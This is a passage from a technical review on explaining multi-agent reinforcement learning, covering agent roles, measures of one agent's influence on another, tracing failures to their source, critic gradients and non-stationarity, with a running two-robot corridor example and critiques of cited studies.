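Poupart and colleagues argue mainly for *post-hoc* methods, which explain a network after training. The alternative is to build agents from readable parts, such as decision trees, but they argue that such designs are hard to scale to several agents, often reduce performance and can fail to capture behaviour that emerges from interaction. Post-hoc methods do not change the architecture, so researchers can use them on existing systems. Proposed uses include finding teams by partitioning the weights of the network that combines the agents' values, and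 improving a swarm's coordination by adjusting the agents' internal activity.

It is a position paper without experiments, and it calls its research directions speculative. The paper also acknowledges that post-hoc methods often produce measures with little predictive power, and that there are no known correct explanations to check them against. It favours these methods because they take less computation and are more flexible, which are good reasons to prefer them for large networks. But a post-hoc explanation of A's actor still describes it in terms of A's inputs. It explains the team's behaviour only when an analyst combines it with information about the other agents. The paper suggests ways to do this, but there is no evidence yet that they work.

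Gross and colleagues point out that engineers can apply single-agent methods for finding failures to a team unchanged, but these methods don't check whether the agents' expectations of their common future agree. The team can fail even when every agent chooses the best action by its own estimates.

### Agent numbers and roles

To combine accounts of several agents, an analyst must decide what counts as the same agent from one episode to the next. The obvious choice is to go by the agent's number, which serves as its *identity*. A *role* is a job within the team, such as going first or keeping goal, that different agents may do at different times.

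With the light at the corridor, a display that gives each robot its own colour shows A entering first in some episodes and waiting in others, and B doing the opposite, so both look erratic. If the display instead assigns one colour to whichever robot goes first and another to whichever waits, every episode looks the same, because the division of labour is stable and only the robots filling the two roles change.

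Such swaps are easy when agents are interchangeable, for example when they all run copies of one network. Identical networks respond identically to the same observation, but agents in different positions observe different things, so they may act differently. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) calls this "behavioral typing". Designers can produce it by adding each agent's number to its observation, or by letting the agents observe enough to infer their roles. In one of the paper's tasks, identical agents could divide several goals among themselves once they could sense one another from far enough away.

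Football analysts met the same problem in records of players' movements. *Statistical analysis of team formation and player roles in football* (Baouan, 2025) plots each Rennes player's average position and spread in a match against Nantes as an ellipse. The ellipses overlap so heavily that they show little of the formation. Part of the overlap comes from the team moving up and down the pitch as a block, and measuring positions relative to the team's centre removes that part. But overlap can also come from players swapping roles or the team changing its formation during the match.

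Baouan therefore models the players' positions as Y = ΠX. X lists a location for each role, drawn from that role's usual area, and Π is a hidden permutation that assigns roles to players at each moment. Eleven players have 11!, or 39,916,800, possible assignments. To make this computable, Baouan discards swaps between players whose positions hardly overlap. It is often unclear whether two nearby players have swapped roles, so the model estimates the probability of each remaining assignment along with the role areas. *Identifying Team Style in Soccer using Formations from Spatiotemporal Tracking Data* uses an older method that gives each player exactly one role at every moment. Its plots show players continually exchanging positions while the team's structure stays visible.

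A designer of visual analytics could borrow this technique, but a method that has to fill every role will do so even when the team has no roles. If both coin-tossing robots enter, it must still label one of them as the robot that waits. The display should therefore show how well each agent fits its assigned role. Some methods, such as *R3DM* (2025), which trains agents to develop distinct roles, also require the researcher to choose the number of roles in advance.

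Roles can also change within a single episode. In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained agents for StarCraft II battles with a network that computes each agent's role from its current observation. At the first step of one battle, the roles reflected the agents' positions, which helped them form an attacking arc. By step 8, the roles depended on remaining health, so that healthier units shielded injured ones. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows groups changing during a battle in the same game. One unit drew all the enemy fire while two others attacked. The team then re-formed its groups to repeat the manoeuvre, and the survivors finally fought as one group. A display that assigns agents to groups only once per episode would hide these changes.

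Sometimes, though, a role stays with one agent. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) found that in simulated five-a-side football, physically identical agents with separate policies developed distinct roles, and agent 5 became the goalkeeper. Colouring agents by number works well for that team. Numbers also matter when one machine is faulty. If robot B's camera is faulty, B will make mistakes both when it should go first and when it should wait. A display organised only by role would split those mistakes between the two roles and hide that they all come from B.

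## What it means for one agent to influence another

Displays of multi-agent systems often draw influence as an arrow or band from one agent to another, as in the chord diagram of *MARLens*. Tools calculate these arrows from quite different quantities. *Influence* here means the change in one agent's behaviour or value that results from intervening on another agent. Some common measures involve no intervention, while others intervene on an action, a message or a whole course of training. The table illustrates five possible meanings of an arrow from robot A to robot B, using the corridor robots whose light shows green to one and red to the other.

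| What an arrow from A to B may stand for | How an analyst would establish it | Result with the light |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated actions | Compare the robots' recorded actions | Each action determines the other |
| An effect through the environment | Force A's action and see what happens to B | B chooses as before, but its reward changes |
| A message | Change what B receives from A and nothing else | None, since A sends nothing |
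| A critic's sensitivity | Calculate how B's estimated value changes with A's action | Large |
| An effect on learning | Change A's policy during training and compare what B learns | Invisible in the trained robots |

### Correlated actions

*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another. For two robots' actions it is

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

With the light, each of the two joint actions that occur has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the robots acted independently. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the robots' actions share 1 bit of information, the most that two yes-or-no choices can share.

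Now suppose an engineer overrides A's controller so that A always enters, without changing the light. B still sees green in half of the episodes and enters in those. In the notation of causal inference, P(B enters | A enters) = 0, but P(B enters | do(A enters)) = 1/2, where "do" marks a forced action. Forcing A's action therefore has no influence on B's simultaneous choice. It does lower B's average reward from 4 to 0, because the robots now collide in half of the episodes.

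Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, reject mutual information as a general measure of causal strength because a common cause can produce it when neither variable affects the other. Teams have many common causes, since their members often see the same map, opponents or clock. Shuffling the actions between episodes, as in the previous section, can likewise detect that actions are aligned but not why.

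Measures based on prediction can also miss influence that exists. *Transfer entropy* is the information that A's past adds about B's next action when B's own past is already known. If each corridor robot copies what the other did in the previous episode, B's next action will match A's last one, which copied B's action from the episode before that. B's own past therefore predicts its next action perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero, yet forcing A to act differently once would change what B does next. Janzing and colleagues discuss this kind of mutual copying and show that, in a simplified version with only one causal arrow in each direction, transfer entropy is 0 bits where the influence should be 1 bit.

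### A counterfactual definition

An early definition for deep reinforcement learning avoids both errors by asking what the second agent would have done if the first had acted differently. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it as an extra reward, to encourage agents to affect one another. Suppose agent k acts and agent j sees the action before choosing its own. The calculation takes j's action probabilities given what k did. It then replaces k's action with each alternative, weights the results by how likely k was to choose that alternative, and averages them. The influence is the difference between the two distributions:

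c = D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ) ]

Here sⱼ is what j observes, the sum runs over k's possible actions ã, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The full calculation also holds j's memory fixed, because it may reflect earlier events that affected both agents.

If the corridor has no light, A can move first, tossing a coin to decide whether to enter, and B can see A's move and do the opposite. After A enters, B's probability of entering is 0, while its average over A's two possible actions is 1/2, so the divergence is 1 bit. If the robots choose simultaneously, B cannot respond to A's move and the influence is zero. Jaques and colleagues therefore required the influencing agents to act first in their initial experiment, so influence ran in only one direction. Later they measured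 effects on the next time step instead, which allowed every agent to influence every other.

The result depends on how often A takes each action as well as on how B responds. If A enters 90 percent of the time, the influence is about 0.15 bits when it enters and 3.3 bits when it waits, an average of 0.47. If A always enters, the influence is zero, although B would still react if A ever waited. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the factual influence that one variable has from the potential influence it could have if its values varied in whatever way made that influence largest. A display of factual influence will show no arrow from an agent that never varies its behaviour, even if the whole team depends on it.

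In Cleanup, one of the test games, agents gather apples and clean a river. An agent trained with the influence reward learned to move only when it was heading for an apple, so another agent that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. In further experiments, where agents sent messages, an agent's influence exceeded its mean in fewer than 10 percent of time steps. An arrow showing average influence over a whole episode would make such brief moments look like weak but constant influence.

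Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can also influence another without cooperating. For example, a robot parked in the corridor would greatly influence any robot that needed to pass.

### Effects that pass through the environment

In most multi-agent tasks the agents act at the same time, and one affects another by changing what the other later sees or can do. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates these delayed effects. It holds the state and the other agents' actions fixed at a given moment, replaces one agent's action with alternatives (64 in the main experiments), and predicts what follows with a learned model of the environment. After the first step every agent follows its own policy again, so the change can spread through the others' responses. The agent's score is the average distance between its teammates' predicted futures under the real action and under the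 alternatives. The alternatives are drawn from all valid actions, so an agent that acts predictably can still have a high score.

When a team is chasing prey, for example, an agent may step aside, which doesn't help the chase at that moment but lets a teammate reach a better position a few steps later. In another case, an agent forces a teammate off its route, which is a strong but harmful effect. Yu and colleagues therefore reward influence mainly when the team's step turned out better than its critic had estimated. Without this filter, the average win rate on three StarCraft II battles fell from 88.8 to 84.4 percent.

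They also checked how well the predicted effects separated actions with large true effects from actions with small ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.94 for predictions one step ahead, 0.90 for three steps, 0.58 for eight and 0.49 for ten. The agents' win rate peaked at three steps. At ten steps it was 68.2 percent, lower than the 75.6 percent achieved by agents trained on the same battles without an influence reward. An arrow based on a learned model may therefore be reliable over a few steps and meaningless over ten, and viewers can't tell the difference by looking at it.

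*MA-WAM* (2026) presents a similar calculation as a heatmap. The horizontal axis shows the agent whose action is changed, and the vertical axis shows the agent affected. Each cell gives the change in the affected agent's predicted next observation. In two examples, these maps correlated at 0.96 and 0.93 with the weights the model uses to route information between agents. This agreement is a good sign that the routing weights reflect the model's own predictions, but it does not test those predictions against the environment.

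*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures effects on teammates' policies instead of on their positions. The method splits each simultaneous step into smaller ones in which agents move one at a time, and after each move it recalculates the policies of the agents yet to move. In the paper's example, one agent steps on a key that unlocks a door, and its teammate's policy becomes more certain about going through. The paper points out that in the real game the teammate had already chosen its action. The method therefore credits the first agent with an effect that could only come later. At the corridor, if B's camera showed A entering, the method would find that A affects B's policy, even though B chose its actual action before seeing that.

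An action may affect the outcome directly through the environment or through how other agents respond, and an analyst may need to know which. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) consider a simulated hospital where an AI system suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. A different suggestion might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. The method isolates the effect through the clinician by working out how the clinician would have behaved after the alternative suggestion, then replaying the case with the AI's original actions and the clinician's changed ones.

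The group's later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, divides the whole effect. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an estimated 82 percent chance of success. About 37 of those points came through the later decisions of the AI and the clinician, and about 45 through the patient's condition. These figures can't be calculated from a log alone, because different causal models can fit the same records and imply different counterfactuals. The method chooses between them by assuming a particular form for the randomness. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of language-model agents, presents this work as a foundation for finding the causes of failures in those teams.

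### Signalling and listening

Messages are the easiest kind of influence to picture, but they are also among the easiest to misread. Suppose corridor robot A sends "go" whenever it enters. The message perfectly predicts A's action and, with the light in place, B's action too, even if B's network ignores every message it receives.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) introduced terms for the two halves of communication. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if changing the messages it receives changes its behaviour. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling. A common one, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action.

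In one experiment, pairs of agents learned to play small games in which each agent's table of rewards changed every round and the agents could exchange messages before acting. Speaker consistency was clearly above zero, and an observer could predict one agent's next move from its messages. But changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89.3 percent of games with two actions per agent and 99.9 percent of games with eight.

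Next, Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before they arrived, so the messages could not be useful. With two actions per agent, speaker consistency was 0.198, compared with 0.202 for normal messages. Speaker consistency stayed nearly as high because each agent computed its action and its message from the same internal layers. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the action they called for, so the messages correlated with the actions by accident. When the agents used separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

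These experiments are old and use tiny games, but the distinction applies to any display that labels messages by when agents send them. Correlating A's messages with B's actions can also mislead. If A always announces its move truthfully and B picks the best reply, B's reply to the same message will vary with the rewards in each round. Averaged over many rounds, the correlation can vanish even though B listens every time. Switching the messages off is also a poor test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend holding the listener's other inputs fixed, substituting each possible message and measuring the change in the listener's action probabilities. Jaques and colleagues used the same kind of counterfactual.

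Influence through messages is more likely to be helpful than influence through physical actions, since a listener can learn to ignore messages that don't help it. In experiments by Jaques and colleagues, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in the game Cleanup and 0.34 in the game Harvest. The use of terms such as "listening" has since shifted, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening even if it disregards a message after processing it. By that definition, a test that measures only actions can miss listening.

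### Effects on another agent's learning

One agent can also influence what another learns during training. Suppose A enters the corridor in every training episode. B earns −4 whenever it enters and 4 whenever it waits, so it learns to wait. If an engineer later forces A to wait, B will still wait, because its trained policy does not depend on A's action. No intervention on the trained robots can reveal that B learned this policy because of A's behavior during training.

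Algorithms for *opponent shaping* deliberately exploit this kind of influence. An ordinary learner improves its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if the other agent's policy parameters θ₂ were fixed. The method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) instead improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the update the other agent is about to make. The first agent can then choose its own parameters θ₁ partly for their effect on that update.

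This required access to the other agent's parameters. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an update rule that, once trained, uses only an agent's own experience and rewards (*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*). It had the best average score in tournaments across five games, including against methods that could inspect their opponents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can also steer and exploit their co-players' learning in repeated games. To display this influence, a tool needs saved versions of both agents from throughout training, and ideally a second training run in which one agent behaved differently.

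### Tracing a failure back to its source

Influence matters most to an engineer when several agents are misbehaving. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to identify the agent that failed first, which they call Patient-0, and to draw how the failure spread. A small fault in one agent can cause a larger disturbance in a more sensitive teammate, so the teammate may show symptoms first, and blaming it for the failure is a *downstream-first* error.

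Their method has two stages. The first examines each agent's policy on its own:

1. Take the agent's current observation o and its preferred action a*, and compute the cost J(o) = −log π(a* | o). The cost is low when the agent strongly prefers that action.
2. Change the observation by a small amount η and compute the cost again for the same action.
3. Subtract the value that a straight-line extrapolation would give: J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o)·η]. This *Taylor remainder* is roughly ½ηᵀHη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so it measures how sharply the cost curves.
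4. Flag the agent when the remainder rises well above its usual range in fault-free episodes. The first agent flagged is the candidate source.

For example, suppose the agent chooses its preferred action with probability 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.105. The slope predicts a loss of 0.125 after a small change in what the agent sees, but the probability actually drops to 0.7 and the loss rises to 0.357. The remainder, which is the actual loss minus the predicted loss, is about 0.23. It shows that the agent is in a fragile state, where a slight change in what it sees could change what it does.

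The second stage uses the critics to check the candidate. MADDPG's critics take every agent's action as input, so one can differentiate agent i's critic, Qᵢ, with respect to another agent j's action. At each step, Shefin and colleagues compute two quantities from the cost −Qᵢ. G, the length of the gradient g, measures how strongly agent i's estimated value responds to a small change in agent j's action. D = gᵀHg, where H now contains the critic's second derivatives with respect to j's action, shows how that response changes in the direction of increasing cost. The response grows steeper if D is positive, which they interpret as amplification, and levels off if D is negative.

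The traceback starts from the flagged agent and looks at a short period before the alarm. For every other agent, it adds up how far that agent's Taylor remainder departed from normal, counting only steps where D is positive and giving recent steps more weight. It then moves to the agent with the highest total and repeats from there. It stops when no remaining influence is worth following or when the path would return to an agent already on it. The last agent reached is the presumed source.

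The results appear in a *contagion graph*. Its nodes are agents in the order of their alarms, and each shows how long the agent's policy stayed unstable. An arrow from j to k shows the average of G between their two alarms, together with the percentage of steps on which G was high and D positive. The graph omits arrows weaker than a set fraction of the strongest one pointing at the same agent.

In one episode with five agents, researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 raised the first alarm at step 7, while agent 3's signal stayed low. The traceback led from agent 1 to agent 3, correcting the error of treating agent 1 as the source.

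Shefin and colleagues tested the method on Simple Spread, where agents must cover a set of landmarks, and on a StarCraft II battle with three agents. They used MADDPG and HATRPO, which limits how far each update can move a policy. In each episode they made one agent act harmfully for a short time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task and algorithm | Source found by first stage | Downstream-first errors corrected | Source found after both stages | Longer instability at critical moments |
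|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7 | 66.9 | 98.6 | 77.7 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1 | 66.7 | 99.4 | 74.0 |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1 | 40.1 | 92.8 | 71.3 |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9 | 48.6 | 99.2 | 82.4 |
| StarCraft II, MADDPG | 84.0 | 70.8 | 88.2 | 54.5 |
| StarCraft II, HATRPO | 94.8 | 67.7 | 98.3 | 59.7 |

The first stage alone finds the source in 84.0 to 99.1 percent of cases, without any information about how the agents affect one another, and the traceback raises this to between 88.2 and 99.4 percent. The correction rates of 40.1 to 70.8 percent are less impressive than they look, because someone who knew that the flagged agent was not the source and guessed among the rest would be right half the time with three agents and a quarter of the time with five. The traceback does better than that, and its task is harder,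 because it must also recognise when the first stage was right.

The figures in the row for MADDPG on StarCraft II are not quite consistent. The first stage was wrong in 16 percent of cases. Correcting 70.8 percent of those would have raised overall accuracy to about 95 percent, but the reported figure is 88.2 percent. Either many of the errors were of some other kind, or the traceback also changed correct answers into wrong ones.

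### A critic's sensitivity and the real effect

The arrows in a contagion graph come from derivatives of a critic, which is a learned estimate. The link between the arrows and the agents is even less direct for HATRPO, which trains no critic with individual actions as inputs. Shefin and colleagues fitted one afterwards, purely for the analysis, so the agents never learned from it.

A critic can predict values accurately and still get their slopes badly wrong. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a smooth curve changes its values by at most 0.01, but it can change the slope by up to 10 and the second derivative by up to 10,000. Research on single agents treats this as a practical problem, because many algorithms improve the actor by following the critic's slope. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) argues that reducing a critic's prediction error does not guarantee a slope that is useful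 for training. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) calls it an open problem whether leading methods produce accurate slopes, and *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns of large, spurious slopes. A contagion graph requires both the slope and the curvature with respect to another agent's action, including during a failure, when the team may be in situations that were rare in training.

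The corridor example shows a further difficulty. If A enters with probability x and B with probability y, the expected reward is 4x + 4y − 12xy. An exact critic has slope 4 − 12x with respect to B's probability, which is −8 when A enters and 4 when A waits. A's value depends heavily on B, even though B's action has no effect on A's choice when the light is present. The second derivative with respect to y is zero everywhere, so D is also zero, and the traceback would count no steps and leave the first stage's answer unchanged. The same is true of any exact critic over a finite set of actions, because the expected value is linear in each agent's action probabilities.

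A neural critic's output may still curve between discrete actions. StarCraft II agents choose from a fixed list of actions, so Shefin and colleagues use a continuous approximation to compute derivatives. Some of the curvature they measure may come from this approximation and from the shape of the network. They suggest that a better approximation could improve the derivatives on such tasks.

Their best answer to these doubts is an experiment that compared two moments in the same episode for each ordered pair of agents: a "critical" moment, when G was high and D positive, and a "robust" moment, when G was low and D was zero or negative. They disturbed the first agent equally at both moments and measured how long the second agent's policy stayed unstable. If the critic's derivatives were noise, the instability should last longer after the critical moment about half the time. On Simple Spread,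 it lasted longer in 71.3 to 82.4 percent of comparisons, which is good evidence that the derivatives carry information about what happens in the environment.

On StarCraft II the advantage was small, at 54.5 percent with MADDPG and 59.7 percent with HATRPO. The experiment compared six ordered pairs in each of 100 basic episodes, so 54.5 percent means 327 wins out of 600, where chance would give 300. That difference would be barely distinguishable from luck even if the comparisons were independent, and comparisons from the same episode probably are not.

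The test measured instability, meaning a high Taylor remainder, so it shows that the critic's derivatives predict fragile policies, which is not the same as predicting bad results. When the comparison used lost reward instead, the critical moment did more damage in only 47.7 to 62.3 percent of cases. The paper describes the instability measure as better than the reward and value measures by more than 20 points in most cases, but its table shows a lead of that size over both in only two of the six settings.

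The experiment is also better evidence of when influence occurs than of which agent it comes from, because it compares two moments for the same pair of agents. At a critical moment, the agents might be so crowded together that disturbing any of them would have upset the rest. A test of whether an arrow starts at the right agent would disturb different agents at the same moment and check whether disturbing the one with the strongest arrow does the most harm. This test is possible with a simulator that can return to a saved state, and it would measure the real effect directly, much as Yu and colleagues checked their model's predictions.

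Shefin and colleagues report no baseline for finding the source of a failure because, they say, earlier methods detect anomalies without identifying the first agent to fail. They could still have compared their method with a simpler one. In their tests, the faulty agent's actions departed from its own policy, so an engineer with the policies and the log could look for the first action that was unlikely under the agent's policy. This might work as well as the two-stage method on such faults, but it would miss a broken sensor, because the agent would still be following its policy, only with false information.

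The paper lists several other limits: the critic must be differentiable, the results depend on the chosen thresholds and time windows, and the second derivatives take extra computation. The method also assumes that each failure starts with one agent. When two coin-tossing robots collide in the corridor, both have followed their policies exactly, so neither is Patient-0.

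## Non-stationarity when agents learn at the same time

Most of the influence measures described so far apply to trained agents whose policies no longer change. During training, all the policies change at once, which makes each agent's environment non-stationary. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) argues that non-stationarity sets multi-agent learning apart from single-agent learning, where it is enough to converge on one fixed optimal strategy. It also makes charts harder for analysts to interpret, since a chart of one agent's values can change completely between two checkpoints because of something another agent learned.

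### One agent's view of the environment

In a Markov game, the next state depends on the joint action through probabilities T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), which stay the same throughout training. But agent i controls only its own action. The probabilities it faces are an average over what the others might do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability of those actions under their policies in state s, and the sum runs over every combination of the other agents' actions. Replacing T with agent i's reward gives its expected reward. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) likewise explains that the transitions and rewards each agent perceives change as the policies change.

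Suppose the corridor robots jam whenever both enter, and robot B enters with probability p. When robot A enters, its probability of a jam is therefore p. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.8, A's chance of a jam rises from 10 to 80 percent, even though the corridor, the rule for jams and robot A have not changed.

When agents see only part of the state, the others act on their own histories, so the average must also run over those histories. The probability of each history depends on every agent's earlier behaviour, including agent i's, so a change in that behaviour can also shift the average.

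### One learner, several learners and frozen policies

A single learner also produces changing data. As its policy changes, so do the states it visits and the values of those states. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows saliency maps for single agents at five points between the start of training and step 995,000, so readers can compare what each agent attended to over time. The environment's transitions and rewards stay fixed throughout. Some of the agents also earn a bonus for reaching situations they cannot yet predict well, and this bonus changes as they learn. But because there is no other learner, any change in an agent's maps comes from the agent and the experience it has collected.

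When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one can change because another has changed its own. Papoudakis and colleagues use the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If agent 1 comes to favour paper, agent 2 learns to play scissors, agent 1 answers with rock, and the two can keep switching in response to each other indefinitely, even though each is learning sensibly from its own experience. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also distinguish opponents that change smoothly from those that change abruptly. In a display that relies on checkpoints, smooth change appears as a trend across several of them, while an abrupt change may leave two quite different checkpoints and no record of when between them it happened.

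Freezing the other agents' policies removes the non-stationarity. The weights in the average stop changing, and agent i faces an ordinary MDP or a partially observable one. Frozen partners may still vary their behaviour. A robot football team, for instance, can switch between set plays as the match develops, but the rule for switching is fixed, so a fuller description of the situation will account for the variation. The problem returns if a partner resumes learning or an engineer replaces it. Robot A's saved values may be accurate for a partner that enters 10 percent of the time but will be badly wrong for a replacement that enters 80 percent of the time.

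### The corridor at two checkpoints

If B enters with probability p, entering is worth −4p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 8p to A, and waiting is worth 4p.

| Probability that B enters | Value to A of entering | Value to A of waiting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 | Enter |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Equal |
| 0.8 | −2.4 | 3.2 | Wait |

If a heat map of these values were saved at two checkpoints, one with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.8, entering would look excellent in the first and like a serious mistake in the second. The values would differ because B had started to enter more often, but an analyst who had only A's maps might conclude that A had discovered a danger in the corridor. Each map is correct for A paired with B as it was at that checkpoint, so the caption should give both agents' versions.

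That assumes A's estimates are up to date, but learned values usually lag behind. Suppose A learns from a replay buffer with half its steps from when p was 0.1 and half from when p was 0.8. The average of p over the buffer is 0.45, which makes entering worth 0.4 and waiting worth 1.8. A heat map of those values would describe a partner that A never faced. Lowe and colleagues give this mixing of old and new partners as a reason why plain experience replay fails for independent learners. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a fix that reweights old experiences to correct for the change in policies, which considerably improved independent Q-learning on a StarCraft task. A projection of the buffer, like Vizarel's, also mixes old and new partners unless it marks when each step was recorded.

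A saliency map of A's actor is less affected by B's learning, because it describes how the saved network responds to its inputs, and that response does not change when B does. If the map highlights B's position, then B's position did affect A's choice. The map does not show why A learned to respond that way, or whether the response still suits the current B. A saliency map of A's critic goes out of date sooner, because it explains an estimate of returns that B helped to produce.

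### What a centralised critic fixes

Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG partly to deal with non-stationarity. Their argument is that once the actions of all agents are known, the environment is stationary even while the policies change:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

Given the current state and the joint action, the distribution of the next state does not depend on which policies chose that action. But later work often stretched this fact about the next state into a claim about values. *Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) asserts that a centralised critic assigns the same value to the same joint observation and joint action at all times, and *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers the critic's non-stationarity resolved once the critic can observe everything.

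In the corridor as first defined, the stronger claim is true. The task has one step, so an exact centralised critic is just the table of four rewards, and no change of policy can alter it. Now let the robots face the corridor twice, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the first round A enters and B waits, which earns 4. In the second round A enters again, and B enters with probability p. The value of the first joint action is then

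Q = 4 + 0.9 × (4 − 8p)

which is 6.88 at p = 0.1 and 1.84 at p = 0.8. The state, the joint action and its immediate result are identical in both cases. The value differs because it includes what B will do next, and knowing B's present action does not settle that. MADDPG's own training target contains the same dependence, since it uses the actions that all the agents' policies would choose at the next step.

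Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that both kinds of critic estimate the return of the current joint policy, so both go partly out of date whenever a policy changes. They still expect centralised critics to cope better, because their training targets do not vary with the action a partner happened to take. Only a critic that estimated the best return any joint policy could achieve would have a completely fixed target, and MADDPG's critics do not estimate that.

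Lyu and colleagues also prove that a fully trained local critic equals the centralised one averaged over the other agents' histories and actions. In the corridor example, a centralised critic holds two values for A's entry, 4 if B waits and −4 if B enters, while a local critic holds only their average, 4 − 8p. The separate values are more useful in a display because an analyst who can see both will understand how the result of entering depends on B, and will not mistake a change in B for a change in the corridor.

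However, the separate values do not show what the actors will learn. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose among three actions, and the best joint action, in which both choose the first, gives a reward of 11. If only one agent chooses the first action, the pair may receive −30 or 0. Against a partner that chooses at random, the first action is therefore worth (11 − 30 + 0) / 3, or about −6.3, while the third is worth about 3.7. A centralised critic quickly learns that the best joint action is worth 11, but each actor's update averages over its partner's actual choices, so the actors move away from that joint action. Someone who saw the 11 in the critic's table might reasonably expect the agents to learn the best joint action, but in experiments with 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on one worth 5.

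### Steady rewards and changing policies

A team's reward curve can level off long before its policies stop changing. If A enters with probability x and B with probability y, the expected reward is 4x + 4y − 12xy. When x is 1/3, the terms in y cancel and the expected reward is 4/3 whatever B does. Until A responded by changing x, B could drift from never entering to always entering without moving the curve, even though the expected reward when A enters would fall from 4 to −4.

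Abdallah (2009), in *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence*, found something similar in a simulation of 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent could carry out a task itself or pass it to a neighbour, and team performance was measured by average task completion time. This average appeared to settle after about 75,000 steps when the agents used a learning algorithm called GIGA-WoLF. Abdallah then plotted the agents' average *policy entropy*, −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a), which is high when an agent spreads its choices evenly and zero when it always makes the same choice. The entropy was still falling over a run of 200,000 steps. In a longer run, completion times began to worsen after about 250,000 steps. Both measures stayed level with a second algorithm, WPL.

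This study is old and covers one task, but it is a clear case where a policy measure showed a problem before the team's performance did. Entropy can also stay the same when a policy changes. If a robot goes from entering 90 percent of the time to 10 percent, its entropy is 0.47 bits at both checkpoints.

Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023) cover that gap with a second measure in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*. *Agent update divergence* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's current policy and its previous one. For the robot that went from 90 to 10 percent, the divergence between those two checkpoints is about 2.5 bits. Khlifi and colleagues interpret persistently high divergence as a sign of a random, exploring policy, but randomness and policy change are separate. A robot that always tosses a fair coin has the maximum entropy,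 1 bit, but zero divergence because its policy never changes, so the two curves are best read together.

Khlifi and colleagues' main case study compares two actor-critic algorithms, MAA2C and MAPPO, on a task where three agents gather food in a grid and may have to combine their strength to pick it up. MAA2C did better than MAPPO, which limits how far each update can move a policy. MAA2C's policies changed slowly at first and then a lot, while MAPPO's seemed to get stuck early and stay stuck for over a million steps. The researchers suspect that MAPPO's limit on updates was badly set for this task, which is plausible, but they did not test other limits.

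The case study is weak evidence about individual agents. It uses a single training run, and the agents share one network, so their curves look much alike. A study of agents with separate networks would better test whether the diagnostics can find one unstable learner among stable teammates.

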